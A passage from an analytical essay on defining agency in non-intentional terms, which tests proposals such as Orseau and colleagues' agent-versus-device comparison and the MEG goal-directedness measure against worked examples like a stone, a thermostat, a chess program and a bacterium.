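Figà-Talamanca asks us to imagine a severed tentacle that grasps a piece of food and bends exactly as it did when attached to the octopus. The original movement counted as fetching, rather than inspecting or twitching, only because it brought food to the octopus's mouth. He concludes that the tentacle lacks functional unity, which a system has when it both generates its own goals and pursues them. He thinks the octopus's brain lacks it as well, and that AI systems depend on their users in much the same way as the tentacle depends on the octopus.

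Figà-Talamanca says we can describe each sailor's steering or calculating in intentional terms even in isolation. This is his answer to the objection that a sailor's work also makes sense only as part of a voyage. It distinguishes sailors from tentacles, but it relies on intentions, which he says functional unity does not require. Besides, predicting where the tentacle will bend doesn't require deciding whether it is fetching anything, so a defender of the three conditions could accept that the tentacle is a small agent inside a larger one.

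### Predicting a system by its effects

A more direct definition of agency by prediction came up in an online discussion about detecting agents. Under this proposal, a system has agency to the degree that good models of it predict its behaviour in terms of its high-level effects on its surroundings. For instance, one would predict a chess program's moves by working out which ones lead to a won game.

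A good model is unusually accurate for its length. Calling the Earth a sphere is a good description because other descriptions of that length are much less accurate. To judge a model of one part of the world, one combines it with a perfect description of everything else and checks how accurate the combined description is for its length.

Some made-up but plausible figures show how a model's length matters. Suppose a chess program makes 40 moves in a game and has 30 legal moves each time. Recording its moves without any model takes log₂ 30, or about 4.9 bits, per move, which is 196 bits per game. If the aim of winning narrows the options to six equally likely moves, each move takes log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits, and the game takes 103 bits. This saves 93 bits per game, so if it takes 1,000 bits to state the aim and explain how to judge a position, the total description is shorter with this model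 than without it from the eleventh game on. The program's code predicts every move exactly, but if the code is a million bits long, it gives a shorter total description than the aim does only after nearly 10,000 games.

So if the best model is the one with the shortest total description, the program has a lot of agency for the first 10,000 games and much less afterwards, although nothing about it has changed. One could avoid this by fixing the length of the record or by penalising long models more heavily. The proposal leaves open how to trade accuracy against length, which effects are high-level, and how to measure the "degree". The commenter who proposed it acknowledged these gaps and hoped that the remaining notions would be easier to work with than agency.

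Even in this form, the definition handles the four cases reasonably. Very simple systems cannot score highly, because mentioning their effects hardly shortens the description. "On below 19 degrees, off above" is as short as "keeps the room near 19 degrees" and more exact, and no description of the stone is better than "stays put". The bacterium scores somewhere in between, because "ends up near the food" is short and useful, but the rule about tumbling is also fairly short and predicts more of the bacterium's movements. The chess program scores highly only while it is connected to a game.

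The definition tends not to separate agency from power. If someone gives a woman an army, her high-level effects become more important for predicting what happens around her, so her agency goes up. The commenter was unsure whether this was a fault, and suggested defining power separately, as the degree to which something has large effects on the systems that contain it.

A boulder rolling down a rough hillside is a more serious problem. Its path depends on every bump, so a full description is long, but anyone can predict that it will end up blocking the road at the bottom. That prediction is a short, accurate model of the boulder in terms of a large effect on its surroundings. The remark about simple systems does not help, because the hillside is not simple. One could add that an agent would find another way to the road if somebody built a wall across the slope, but then the definition would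 depend on what a system would do under changed conditions as well as how well we can predict what it does now.

### Three classes of information processing

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, distrust definitions based on behaviour, because very different mechanisms can behave alike. They look instead at how a system transforms its input. Writing I for the input, R for the output and ε for random noise, they distinguish three classes:

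- Class I: R(t) = α(t) I(t) + ε(t). The system multiplies its input by a factor α, which can drift over time but never depends on the input.
- Class II: R(t) = T[I(t)] + ε(t). The transformation T can reshape the input and make use of past inputs, but T itself is fixed.
- Class III: Rₜ = Tₜ[Iₜ] + εₜ, where Tₜ₊₁ = G(Tₜ, Rₜ). Each output alters the transformation that the system will apply to its next input.

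Kagan and colleagues claim that a system must belong to Class III to be an agent, but that belonging to Class III is not enough. They illustrate the difference between Class II and Class III with simulations of a memristor, an electronic component whose resistance depends on the voltage or current it has received. When they drive an ordinary memristor with a regular wave and plot its output against its input, the plot traces the same loop repeatedly. This shows memory without adaptation, so the component is in Class II. They then add a slow mechanism that adjusts its sensitivity according to its recent activity. The loop now drifts, which puts the component in Class III. If belonging to Class III were enough, this modified memristor would count as an agent, though few people would call it one.

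They have more trouble classifying thermostats. They place "classical on/off thermostats" in Class I and "Bang Bang" thermostats in Class II, but engineers use "bang-bang" for control that switches fully on or fully off. It is also supposed to be possible to work out a Class I system's input from its output, apart from noise, but knowing that the heater is on doesn't tell anyone whether the room is at 10 degrees or 15. The switch in their Class I simulation follows a timetable regardless of its input, so it behaves more like a timer than a thermostat.

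The two placements make more sense as a difference in memory. A thermostat with a single threshold needs no memory. One that turns on at 18 degrees and off at 20 has to store whether it is on, because at 19 degrees it could be either on or off. This difference probably doesn't make the second kind closer to being an agent.

The chess program belongs in Class II because its code never changes, so it cannot be an agent however well it plays. The bacterium plausibly reaches Class III because its receptors adjust. Even the stone seems to fit Class II, since its temperature depends on past as well as present sunshine, like the output of an electronic filter that Kagan and colleagues list in that class. If expanding in the heat cracks the stone, and the cracks change how it will respond to the next hot day, it seems to meet the formula for Class III as well.

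The objection about Menace applies here too. In the Class III formulas, the rule G is fixed, and Kagan and colleagues describe the changing transformation T as a state variable. If we count T as part of the system's state, a Class III system becomes a system with a fixed rule and more memory. They keep the ordinary memristor in Class II for the same reason, because its resistance changes but the form of the law does not. Yet they put recurrent neural networks, which feed their own activity back in as input, in Class III. A trained network applies the same rule at every step, so by the standard they use for the memristor it should be in Class II. Kagan and colleagues want agency to be an objective feature of the system, so this is a bigger problem for them than for Floridi and Sanders, who accept that agency depends on the level of description.

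### Choice, effect and asymmetry

Hafez, Nazeri and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence*, define agency by measurements on three variables: the state S that a system has available, its action A, and the state S′ that follows. As before, H is uncertainty in bits, I is mutual information and the bar means "given". A system has agency when it meets three conditions:

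- Choice: H(A | S) > 0. The available state does not completely fix the action.
- Effect: I(A; S′ | S) > 0. The action helps predict what comes next, beyond what the state already predicts.
- Predictive asymmetry: ΔH = H(S′ | S, A) − H(S, A | S′) is not zero. Predicting the outcome from the state and action is easier or harder than working backwards from the outcome.

For comparison, Hafez and colleagues simulated a double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from the end of another, whose movements can be chaotic. It has no action variable, and the average asymmetry over 300 runs had a magnitude of about a millionth of a bit or less in each of two batches. For trained programs controlling a simulated running robot, the asymmetry averaged −0.56. The researchers take this contrast as a sign of agency.

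A little algebra suggests that the contrast reveals less than it seems to. For any two variables X and Y, H(X | Y) − H(Y | X) = H(X) − H(Y). It follows that

ΔH = H(S′) − H(S, A) = H(S′) − H(S) − H(A | S).

Once a system has settled into a steady pattern, its state is equally uncertain at every step, so H(S′) = H(S) and ΔH = −H(A | S). The asymmetry condition then repeats the choice condition. Without an action variable, ΔH is zero for any steady process, including a series of dice throws, so we learn little about pendulums in particular from finding that ΔH is zero for them.

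The choice condition is not independent either, because any system that meets the effect condition also meets the choice condition. The information an action provides about the outcome, I(A; S′ | S), cannot exceed the uncertainty about the action, H(A | S). In a steady system, then, the effect condition alone determines whether the system meets the definition.

If the available state includes everything the chess program uses to choose its move, H(A | S) is zero and the program fails the choice condition. It then also fails the effect condition, even though its moves change the game, because the formula compares cases with the same state but different actions, and this program has none. The thermostat fails the effect condition for the same reason, although it heats the room. One could repair the effect condition by asking what would happen if somebody forced the system to act differently,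 but the program would still fail the choice condition.

The word "available" might solve this problem. Suppose the program searches less deeply when it is short of time, and the observer sees the board but not the clock. The program will sometimes play different moves in the same position, so it will seem to have a choice to the observer, but not to its programmer, who can see the clock. As with adaptability, a system can lose its agency when an observer learns more about it.

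Randomness can also provide choice where there seems to be no agency. Suppose a heater turns on or off according to a fair coin toss at each step, and the room becomes warm if the heater is on and cold if it is off. The current temperature doesn't help predict the next toss, so H(A | S) is one bit. The toss determines the next temperature, so I(A; S′ | S) is also one bit, and ΔH is −1. This heater therefore meets all three conditions, while the thermostat that keeps the room comfortable meets none.

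The bacterium meets the conditions because its tumbles are partly random and affect where it goes next. A stone has no obvious action, but the conditions don't restrict what counts as one. If the stone contains uranium, we can treat the decay of an atom as its action. The available state doesn't determine when the next atom will decay, and each decay may make a nearby Geiger counter click, so the stone can meet the conditions too.

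### Modelling the surroundings

Barzegar, Margoni and Oriti, in *A minimalist account of agency in physics*, look for a definition of agency that neither counts everything that interacts as an agent nor requires consciousness. They define an agent as a system that processes information, models its surroundings and uses the model in later interactions. The system has to organise information as well as store it. At a minimum, modelling means sorting incoming data into categories. More complex agents have feedback between their models, respond to stored patterns from their past, or simulate situations that have not occurred.

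A system needs very little structure to count as an agent under this definition. Barzegar and colleagues first say that an elementary particle can't be an agent because it has no parts, whereas a system of four electrons could have enough structure. They then allow that a single electron could qualify in principle, if it can categorise its interactions by its position and its spin. They find this counterintuitive and consider raising the threshold. They also accept that whether something is an agent depends on perspective. An atom can be an agent if one regards it as made of particles, but not if one's theory treats it as a single thing.

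The thermostat easily qualifies as an agent, since it sorts temperatures into two categories and acts on the result. The chess program fits the definition much better because it works through positions that may never arise, which matches how Barzegar and colleagues describe the most sophisticated agents. The bacterium also qualifies, and it is hard to say why the stone should not. Its temperature carries information about recent sunshine and affects how much heat it will give off next. Barzegar and colleagues would presumably answer that the stone stores this information without organising it, but they don't give a test of organisation that would include an electron and exclude a stone.

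The table shows how the four things fare under each proposal.

| Condition | Stone | Thermostat | Chess program | Bacterium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interactive, autonomous and adaptable | No at a glance; yes on a long record of temperature | No | No | Yes, unless one observes its receptors |
| Good models use its high-level effects | Hardly at all | Hardly at all | Yes, during a game | To some extent |
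| Class III processing (necessary only) | Passes if heat cracks it | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Choice, effect and asymmetry | Yes if it is radioactive | No | Not if one knows its full state | Yes |
| Models its surroundings | Hard to exclude | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the condition about effects reliably excludes the stone, but it does not reliably exclude the boulder. The other conditions concern memory, noise and the flow of information, which are common in things that nobody considers agents. Making these conditions stricter excludes the chess program before it excludes the stone.

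### Norms and goals under other names

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency*, would say that most of these proposals lack a norm, a standard by which the system's behaviour can succeed or fail. Their own definition requires a system to distinguish itself from its surroundings without an observer's help (individuality), be an active source of its interaction with them (interactional asymmetry), and regulate this activity by a norm of its own (normativity). For simple agents, they use "norm" and "goal" interchangeably.

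They argue for each condition with an example that fails to meet it. Gas in a container has no individuality because the container sets the gas's limits. A kitten being warmed by its mother has individuality, and the warmth meets one of its needs, but it is the mother who is acting. A person with Parkinson's disease is the source of her own tremors, but they are not actions because no norm applies to them. No norm applies to a planet's motion either, since a planet cannot fail to obey the laws of physics in the way that a bacterium can fail to find food.

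Asymmetry is difficult to define. Barandiaran and colleagues reject the requirement that an agent supply the energy for its actions, because a gliding bird lets the wind carry it. They also doubt that statistical measures of influence would work, because a person diving off a cliff and a person falling off it move almost identically for most of the way down. They settle on modulation, meaning that the system sometimes changes the conditions under which it and its surroundings affect each other. The diver does this by jumping, and gravity causes most of the movement after that.

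The final definition describes an agent as a network of processes, each of which depends on at least one other, supports at least one other, and would run down if separated from the rest. The network modulates its interaction with its surroundings in ways that help keep some of these processes going, and its norm is whatever it needs in order to continue. The bacterium qualifies because swimming towards food maintains the chemistry that makes it swim. The stone does not, because it can remain a stone without doing anything. The thermostat and the chess program do not qualify either, because their standards were chosen by their designers and they don't depend on meeting them to keep existing. The thermostat stays intact if the room gets cold, as does the chess program if it loses its king. Metabolism is the main example, but Barandiaran and colleagues allow that social habits or patterns of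 brain activity might also form such networks.

This account classifies the four cases most clearly, but it may still count too many systems as agents. A candle flame melts the wax that fuels it, and its heat changes the flow of air around it, drawing in the fresh air that keeps it burning. Each of these processes depends on the others. This may not be modulation in the intended sense, but the definition does not make clear why.

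Floridi and Sanders do not need a norm, because they require only that a system's rules can change, whether for better or worse, so an eroding stone can satisfy their conditions. Figà-Talamanca restates their adaptability condition to say that the system adjusts its behaviour in order to optimise it. This would exclude the stone, but optimising requires a standard of what is better. Kagan and colleagues' formulas contain no norm either, though the researchers chose target values for the internal activity of their adaptive memristor. Hafez and colleagues' conditions for agency are also free of norms, and the coin-tossing heater meets them.

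Barzegar and colleagues accept a minimal kind of normativity, which they say amounts only to the system using its model in later interactions. But their account of representation requires more. They hold that a model represents the surroundings to the extent that it helps the agent interact with them, and a model can help only if the agent can interact well or badly.

The proposal about high-level effects needs a goal in a weaker sense. To exclude the boulder, it has to single out effects that a system would still bring about if something got in the way. An outcome used for prediction in this way is already a goal, though it need not be a norm. If a forecaster predicts that a bacterium will reach the sugar and it doesn't, the forecaster was wrong, but that alone doesn't mean the bacterium failed at anything. Barandiaran and colleagues think an account of agency has to explain the bacterium's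 failure as well as the forecaster's. Someone who defines agency by prediction can reply that forecasting effects already distinguishes the tremor from a deliberate wave. We can predict the tremor from the rhythm of the shaking, while the wave is easier to predict if we know whose attention the person wants to attract.

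## Comparing a description by goals with a description by mechanism

On one view, an agent is a system whose behaviour is easier to predict from a goal than from a mechanism description, which specifies how inputs and inner states produce outputs without mentioning goals. Perhaps we can predict an agent from its goal while ignoring the mechanism that pursues it, much as we predict a gas from its pressure, volume and temperature while ignoring the molecules. Two chess programs that work quite differently would then belong in the same group, because both have the goal of winning.

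### Inner and outer environments

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, gave an early statement of the idea in *The Sciences of the Artificial* (Simon, 1996). He calls a thing's material and organisation its inner environment, and its surroundings its outer environment. He observes that one can often predict a system's behaviour from its goals and outer environment while assuming very little about its inner environment. For example, an economist who knows only that a firm maximises profit can often work out how a new sales tax will change its prices, without knowing who sets them. Similarly, a visitor to the Arctic can look at the snow and predict that many of the animals will be white. She needs to know that the animals are often hostile to each other, that they rely on sight, and that natural selection or something like it has adapted them, but little else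 about their biology.

Very different internal mechanisms can therefore produce the same behaviour in the same environment, as with birds and aeroplanes. In an essay on economics, Simon describes the limiting case, in which behaviour is perfectly suited to given goals. Such behaviour depends only on those goals and the environment, so watching the actor would reveal nothing about how it makes decisions.

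Real systems adapt less well, and then the inner environment begins to "show through", as Simon puts it. A bridge behaves like a flat road until an excessive load reveals the properties of its materials. An electric motor meant to reverse quickly can do so only as fast as the laws of mechanics and electromagnetism allow. To predict a system near its limits, a forecaster needs to know the goal and some facts about the mechanism.

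Simon's remark is not yet a definition of agency. It covers fur and bridges as well as firms, and it gives no way to tell when a description by goals is better for prediction than a description by mechanism. To find out, one has to predict with both and compare the results.

### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns this comparison into a calculation. An observer who has already chosen the system's boundary watches the system receive an input and produce an output at each step. The observer wants to know the probability that the system is an agent rather than a "device". A device description gives the system's policy directly, while an agent description gives a goal from which the observer derives the policy.

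The observer does not know which device the system might be, so she considers many and gives each device d a weight w_d, with the weights adding up to one. The probability of the recorded outputs, if the system is a device, is the weighted average

M_d(outputs | inputs) = Σ w_d · d(outputs | inputs).

This average is called a mixture. The mixture for agents is the same, except that it averages over goals. A goal here is a utility function u, which assigns a number to each possible course of events. For each goal, the observer works out the best actions at each step, given how the environment responds.

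Real agents make mistakes, so the model assumes an error rate ε. With probability 1 − ε the agent takes one of the best actions, choosing at random if several are equally good, and otherwise it takes one of the others at random. The observer doesn't know ε either, so she averages over all values from 0 to 1. If the record has T steps, and the system took a best action at T⁺ of them, the result is

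π_u(outputs | inputs) = (product of 1/k over all steps) × 1 / [(T + 1) · C(T, T⁺)].

Here k is the number of best actions at a step if the system took one of them, and the number of other actions if it did not. C(T, T⁺) is the number of ways to choose T⁺ steps out of T. For example, if a system makes 20 moves and each is the only best move for a goal, the formula gives the record a probability of 1/21. Guessing each move at random from four options would give the same record a probability of about one in a trillion.

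Averaging over the goals, with a weight w_u for each, gives the agent mixture M_g = Σ w_u · π_u. Orseau and colleagues give agents and devices equal prior probabilities of one half, and Bayes' rule then gives

P(agent | record) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

Some of Dennett's examples illustrate the idea. Newton's laws directly predict that a falling stone follows a parabola, while saying that the stone wants to reach the ground would not explain that path. A thermostat is a borderline case because its rule and its goal are about equally simple. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, includes a neural network that can play well by reacting to the current position, without searching ahead. A mechanism description of this network is mostly a huge list of numbers, but the goal description, "it wants to win at Go", is very short. The network therefore easily qualifies as an agent, although it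 would fail the conditions that require a system to change its own rules.

The comparison also helps with the boulder that ends up blocking a road. The goal of reaching the road predicts where the boulder will stop but not which way it will bounce, and the method scores predictions of every output. If the bumps in the hillside count as inputs, a mechanism description doesn't have to include them. It needs only the laws of motion, which determine how the boulder will respond to each bump.

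### Results in a grid world

Orseau and colleagues tried the method on a triangle that moves up, down, left or right through a grid with walls and four balloons, coloured red, green, blue and magenta. Each of the four possible goals was to reach a particular balloon. The devices could react only to the kind of cell in front of the triangle and to its last move, which gives 24 situations (six kinds of cell times four moves).

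The device mixture predicts the triangle's move in each situation from its earlier moves in that situation. The first time a situation comes up, the mixture assigns each move a probability of 1/4. If the triangle has made the same move on all n earlier visits, the mixture assigns that move a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 4).

The experimenters chose the triangle's paths and calculated each path's negative log likelihood under both mixtures. This is −ln P, where P is the probability that the mixture assigns to the path, so a lower number means a better prediction. The difference between the two numbers is the logarithm of the odds. For the path that goes straight to a balloon, the difference is 18.16 − 11.31 = 6.85, and e^6.85 is about 940, so the odds are about 940 to 1 that the triangle is an agent.

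| Path | Device | Agent | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Over 200 million to 1 for a device |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | About 940 to 1 for an agent |
| Takes 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 83.53 | 72.04 | About 98,000 to 1 for an agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | About 12 to 1 for a device |
| Changes target, and the agent model allows it | 64.49 | 30.30 | About 700 trillion to 1 for an agent |
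| The same path, with no change of target allowed | 64.49 | 92.14 | About a trillion to 1 for a device |

The circling result is easy to reproduce roughly. A triangle circling a two-by-two block of empty cells encounters only four of the 24 situations. After 24 steps it has been in each six times, and the device mixture's score is 17.7. Using the four goals to predict the triangle's moves works worse than guessing every move at random, which would score 34.7 over 25 steps, compared with the agent mixture's 37.48.

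The clumsy route is about 100 times stronger evidence of agency than the perfect one, because the posterior measures how much evidence the record contains, not how well the system pursues its goal, and a long route can contain more evidence than a short one. The blue balloon was also hard to reach, so a system without that goal would have been unlikely to get there.

Random movement looks slightly more like a device, but both mixtures predict it worse than random guessing, which would score 138.6. The method has no third category, so it classifies the triangle as an agent or a device even when both descriptions are poor.

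In the last two rows, the triangle sets off towards one balloon and turns towards another before it arrives. If the agent model assumes a single goal for the whole path, the triangle seems to pursue every goal very badly, and the device mixture wins. Orseau and colleagues also tried a model in which the agent changes its goal at step t with probability 1/(t + 1), and with this change the agent model wins. Allowing for changes of goal is reasonable, since people often change their minds, but the example shows how much the answer depends on what counts as having a goal.

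This is a toy demonstration with four possible goals. The two sides also have different information, since the observer uses a map of the whole grid to work out the best moves, while the devices react to a single cell. Richer devices could change the results, especially over a long record. Suppose that the triangle repeats a 20-step route, that five of the steps offer two equally good moves, and that it always makes the same choice at each of them. This habit is part of the mechanism showing through, in Simon's sense. The goal description would still give each of these choices a probability of one half on every run. A device that reacts to the triangle's position would learn the habit, and with the same learning rule it would overtake the goal description on the 59th run.

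### Goals as compression

We can also read these scores in terms of compression. If a model gives a record the probability P, an ideal code based on that model can store the record in about −log₂ P bits. The straight path to the balloon takes 26.2 bits with the device mixture and 16.3 bits with the agent mixture. *Discovering Agents* (2022) accordingly describes Orseau and colleagues' agents as systems whose behaviour one can compress with respect to an objective.

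The weights in a mixture also correspond to description lengths. For a general version of the method, Orseau and colleagues suggest giving a device a weight of 2^−ℓ, where ℓ is the length in bits of the shortest program for it. They suggest similar weights for goals. A longer rule or goal then has to predict better to make up for its length, as in the earlier chess calculation.

*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) discusses a related formula by the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy, which subtracts the complexity of the goal from the complexity of the policy. A thermostat would score about zero, while a strong chess program would score highly.

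One difficulty is that a short goal description, such as "win at chess", can require a great deal of calculation to turn into a policy. If only length counts, this calculation is ignored for both descriptions, and the device description can include a planning program that works out what to do for any goal. The device description then never has to be longer than the goal description by more than the length of the planner.

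Orseau and colleagues consider penalising devices for computing time, which would count heavily against such a planner. But the agent mixture would still get its planning without penalty, so almost everything might look like an agent. To compensate, they propose penalising goals twice as heavily for their length, with a weight of 2^−2ℓ. This seems arbitrary, and it means that the choice of penalty can change how a system near the borderline is classified. However, the penalty reflects a real limit on prediction, since a goal is of little use to a forecaster who can't work out what would achieve it.

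Xu and Rivera's own measure compares two ways of picking a policy. The first picks a policy at random. The second picks a goal at random and then a policy that is nearly the best for it. A policy is goal-directed to the extent that the second method is more likely than the first to produce it. In small artificial worlds with ten states and four actions, Xu and Rivera trained a classifier to estimate the ratio of these two probabilities from features of the policy. Policies rated more goal-directed tended to spend less time stuck in a single state and to keep more other states within reach. The measure can suggest that a system has some goal without searching for that goal or revealing which one it is, but it compares the policy with random ones, not with a short description of a mechanism.

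### Maximum-entropy goal-directedness

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) propose a measure of how goal-directed a system is, instead of the probability that it is an agent. They say that a system is goal-directed towards a utility function to the extent that we can predict its decisions well by assuming it optimises that function.

This requires a model of how a system with a given goal behaves when it is not perfect. MacDermott and colleagues assume as little as possible. For each average level of success that the system could reach, they take the policy that reaches it while being as random as possible, meaning that it has the highest entropy. If the system makes a single decision d in a situation s, these policies have the form

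π_β(d | s) = exp(β · E[U | d, s]) / Σ exp(β · E[U | d′, s]),

where E[U | d, s] is the expected utility of the decision and the sum covers all the options d′. The number β measures how strongly the goal affects the choice. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β increases the best option becomes almost certain.

The maximum-entropy goal-directedness, or MEG, of a policy π is

MEG(π) = max over β of E_π [ Σ ( ln π_β(D | s) − ln(1/n) ) ],

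where the sum covers the system's decisions D, n is the number of options at each, and E_π is the average when the system follows its actual policy. In words, one chooses the β that predicts the system best and measures how much better it predicts than random guessing.

For example, a mouse stands in the middle of a corridor with cheese at one end, and goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8. Let the utility be +1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. The model gives the right move a probability of e^β / (e^β + e^−β), which equals 0.8 when β = ln 2. The calculation is then:

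- Score of the goal model: 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50.
- Score of random guessing: ln 0.5 = −0.69.
- MEG: −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19.

A mouse that always goes towards the cheese has a MEG score of 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options, while a mouse that chooses at random scores zero. MacDermott and colleagues interpret MEG as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a random one. Twenty choices by a mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time would on average provide about 3.9 units of evidence, or odds of about 47 to 1.

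Multiplying all the utilities by two doesn't change MEG, because halving β gives the same predictions. Multiplying them by −1 doesn't change it either, so a mouse that reliably avoids the cheese gets the same score for goal-directedness towards it as one that reliably finds it. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead. If the goal is unknown, one can calculate MEG for every utility function in some class and take the highest value.

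### What the measure picks up

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in a small grid where a program has to move from one corner to another along the edge of a cliff, while wind sometimes pushes it towards the drop. The program gains 10 points for reaching the goal square, loses 10 for falling off the cliff, and loses one for every other square.

One experiment made the goal easier to reach by extending it from one square to two, three and four. For optimal policies, MEG with respect to the true reward fell from 37.8 with one square to 21.4 with two and 16.8 with three, then rose slightly to 18.9 with four. It fell overall because doing well is weaker evidence of a goal when more policies can do well. When a search for the best-fitting utility function replaced the true reward, the scores stayed between 32 and 36, because the policy always headed for the nearest goal squares and a narrower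 goal therefore predicted its behaviour better. The search gives only a lower bound, since it can stop before it finds the best utility function. With one goal square, it found a score of only 34.3, less than the true reward's 37.8.

In the other experiment, the program usually made the best move but sometimes made a random one. As random moves became more common, both kinds of score fell towards zero. When one move in ten was random, MEG with respect to the true reward had already fallen to 2.4, but searching for other utility functions still gave a score of 26.1.

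This gap probably arises because, in the model, a system makes serious mistakes much less often than minor ones. A program that sometimes moves at random is as likely to step off the cliff as to take a harmless detour, so it does not fit the model of someone who wants to avoid the cliff. In Orseau and colleagues' agent model, the probability of a mistake does not depend on how serious it is, so that model would fit the program well. But it would probably be worse at predicting a person, who may take a slightly longer path without thinking but rarely walks off a cliff.

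The larger difference between the methods is that Orseau and colleagues compare the goal with mechanisms, while MacDermott and colleagues compare it with random behaviour. A thermostat that always turns the heater on when the room is cold and off when it is warm can get the highest possible MEG for each decision, because the goal of a comfortable room predicts its behaviour perfectly, even though a rule about the thermometer would do so equally well. Leaving out the comparison with a mechanism is a serious omission when defining agency, because MEG can show that a goal is useful for prediction, but not that we can drop the mechanism without losing a simpler description.

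MEG excludes the stone, at least if the stone can do only one thing, since ln 1 is zero. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) consider this case and some harder ones in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. If there is no cheese in the grid, a mouse desperately looking for cheese behaves no differently in the model from one wandering at random. The same is true if the cheese is a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. In both cases, the mouse's actions don't affect its utility, so its MEG is zero.

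MacDermott and colleagues reasonably answer that a lack of evidence for a goal does not mean there is no goal. But this means MEG measures how much evidence of a goal a system shows in a particular situation. Someone who wants to define agency would have to say which situations count, or accept that the mouse stops being an agent when someone removes the cheese.

Rajcic and Søgaard also ask how finely to describe a goal. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or anything that will relieve its hunger. In a grid with one piece of cheese, these goals predict the same moves and get the same score. This ambiguity matters less for judging whether the mouse is an agent than for judging what it wants, since it has some goal under all three descriptions.

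### Ability, inner maps and groups

A mouse with a blocked nose may want cheese and still fail to find it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, object that earlier measures, including MEG, confuse pursuing a goal with being good at it. Tom Everitt is one of the creators of MEG. The new measure compares a system's performance with what it could achieve if it made full use of its abilities:

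GD = (actual − random) / (best possible with its abilities − random).

In one task, a language model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm tall, and the model can measure them any number of times, but each measurement is inaccurate. With four blocks to choose from, a random pair makes a tower 15 cm tall on average, and the two tallest average 17 cm. Suppose a model's accuracy in a separate measuring task shows that it could average 16.8 cm, but it actually averages 16.2 cm. It then gains 1.2 cm over a random choice, out of a possible 1.8 cm, so GD = 1.2/1.8, or about 0.67. A model that measures badly could still score 1 if its towers were as tall on average as its measuring accuracy allows.

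Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in March and April 2025 and found that most scored below 1, often because they took fewer measurements when estimating heights was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. For prediction, a model's abilities play the same role as the limits that show through in Simon's account. A forecaster who knew only the goal would expect too tall a tower, and one who also knew the abilities would still expect a slightly taller tower than the model builds. However, the measure cannot identify agents by itself, because someone must first specify the goal and the relevant abilities.

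Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, also look inside the system. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, to move to a goal square in a grid. It chose worse moves when the grid was larger or had more walls, but rotating or reflecting the grid made no significant difference. When the way to the goal led through a locked door, it always fetched the key first. When they removed the door and left the key, it still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and three quarters of its mistaken moves were towards the key.

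The goal of reaching the square predicts most of this behaviour but not the detours. To account for them, a forecaster could assume that the model also has a mild liking for keys, or could look at how the model works. Arghal and colleagues favour combining the two approaches. They trained small classifiers, called probes, on the model's internal activity and recovered a rough map of where the model represents itself and the goal. The model's moves were broadly consistent with this map, so a move that looks like a mistake on the real grid may make sense on the map. Using the map improves prediction, but it restores some of the mechanism that a description by goals was supposed to leave out.

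The mechanism can also consist of parts that have goals. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) treats a group as an agent when one can predict its joint behaviour by treating it as rational and goal-directed. The paper's main example is a common kind of learning program with two parts, an actor and a critic. The actor chooses actions that the critic rates highly, and the critic adjusts its ratings to match the rewards that follow. Neither part has the goal of getting as much reward as possible, but the pair behaves as if it had that goal.

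Jørgensen and colleagues explain this by abstraction. They start with a detailed causal model in which the actor and the critic have separate goals, then look for a simpler model, with one decision-maker and one goal, that faithfully represents it. If there is one, the forecaster can ignore the division between actor and critic. This resembles the closed levels of description discussed earlier, but here the coarse level has to include a goal. The same reasoning could apply to firms, since Simon's economist can predict how a firm will seek profit without knowing what each employee wants.

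### Whether this avoids intentions

None of these comparisons requires a system to contain an intention, so the methods satisfy the inner reading of "without appeal to intentions". In Orseau and colleagues' method, the goal is a term in the observer's sum, and the calculation doesn't use the system's inner workings. AlphaGo's network can count as an agent even if nothing inside it represents winning.

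MacDermott and colleagues' calculation uses only a function that assigns numbers to outcomes. They describe utilities as "hypothesised mental states", but the result would be the same without that interpretation. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) similarly treats the attribution of goals and beliefs as an optional perspective on a system's outward behaviour, which one could also explain by the system's internal state.

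The methods do not satisfy the strict vocabulary reading, because their definitions refer to goals, but they do satisfy the softer one. They can also include something like belief. In the grid world, the observer assumed that the triangle knew where everything was. Orseau and colleagues' general version lets the agent have an incomplete or mistaken model of its environment and update it as it learns. Without allowing for mistaken beliefs, a forecaster could not explain why someone who wants cheese would walk confidently towards an empty cupboard.

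Removing the word "goal" from the definition would not remove the concept, as in Dennett's argument against Skinner. One could write the agent mixture as a long table that gives a probability to every possible sequence of actions, and call a system an agent if this table predicted it better than the device mixture did. This definition would give the same verdicts without mentioning goals, but the only evident reason to choose these probabilities over others is that they describe systems that do well at something.

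The choice of goals for the table also matters. In *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) prove that every deterministic policy is the only optimal policy for some goal. They doubt that optimality for a goal can distinguish agents from non-agents, even in principle.

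## Ruling out goals that would fit any behaviour

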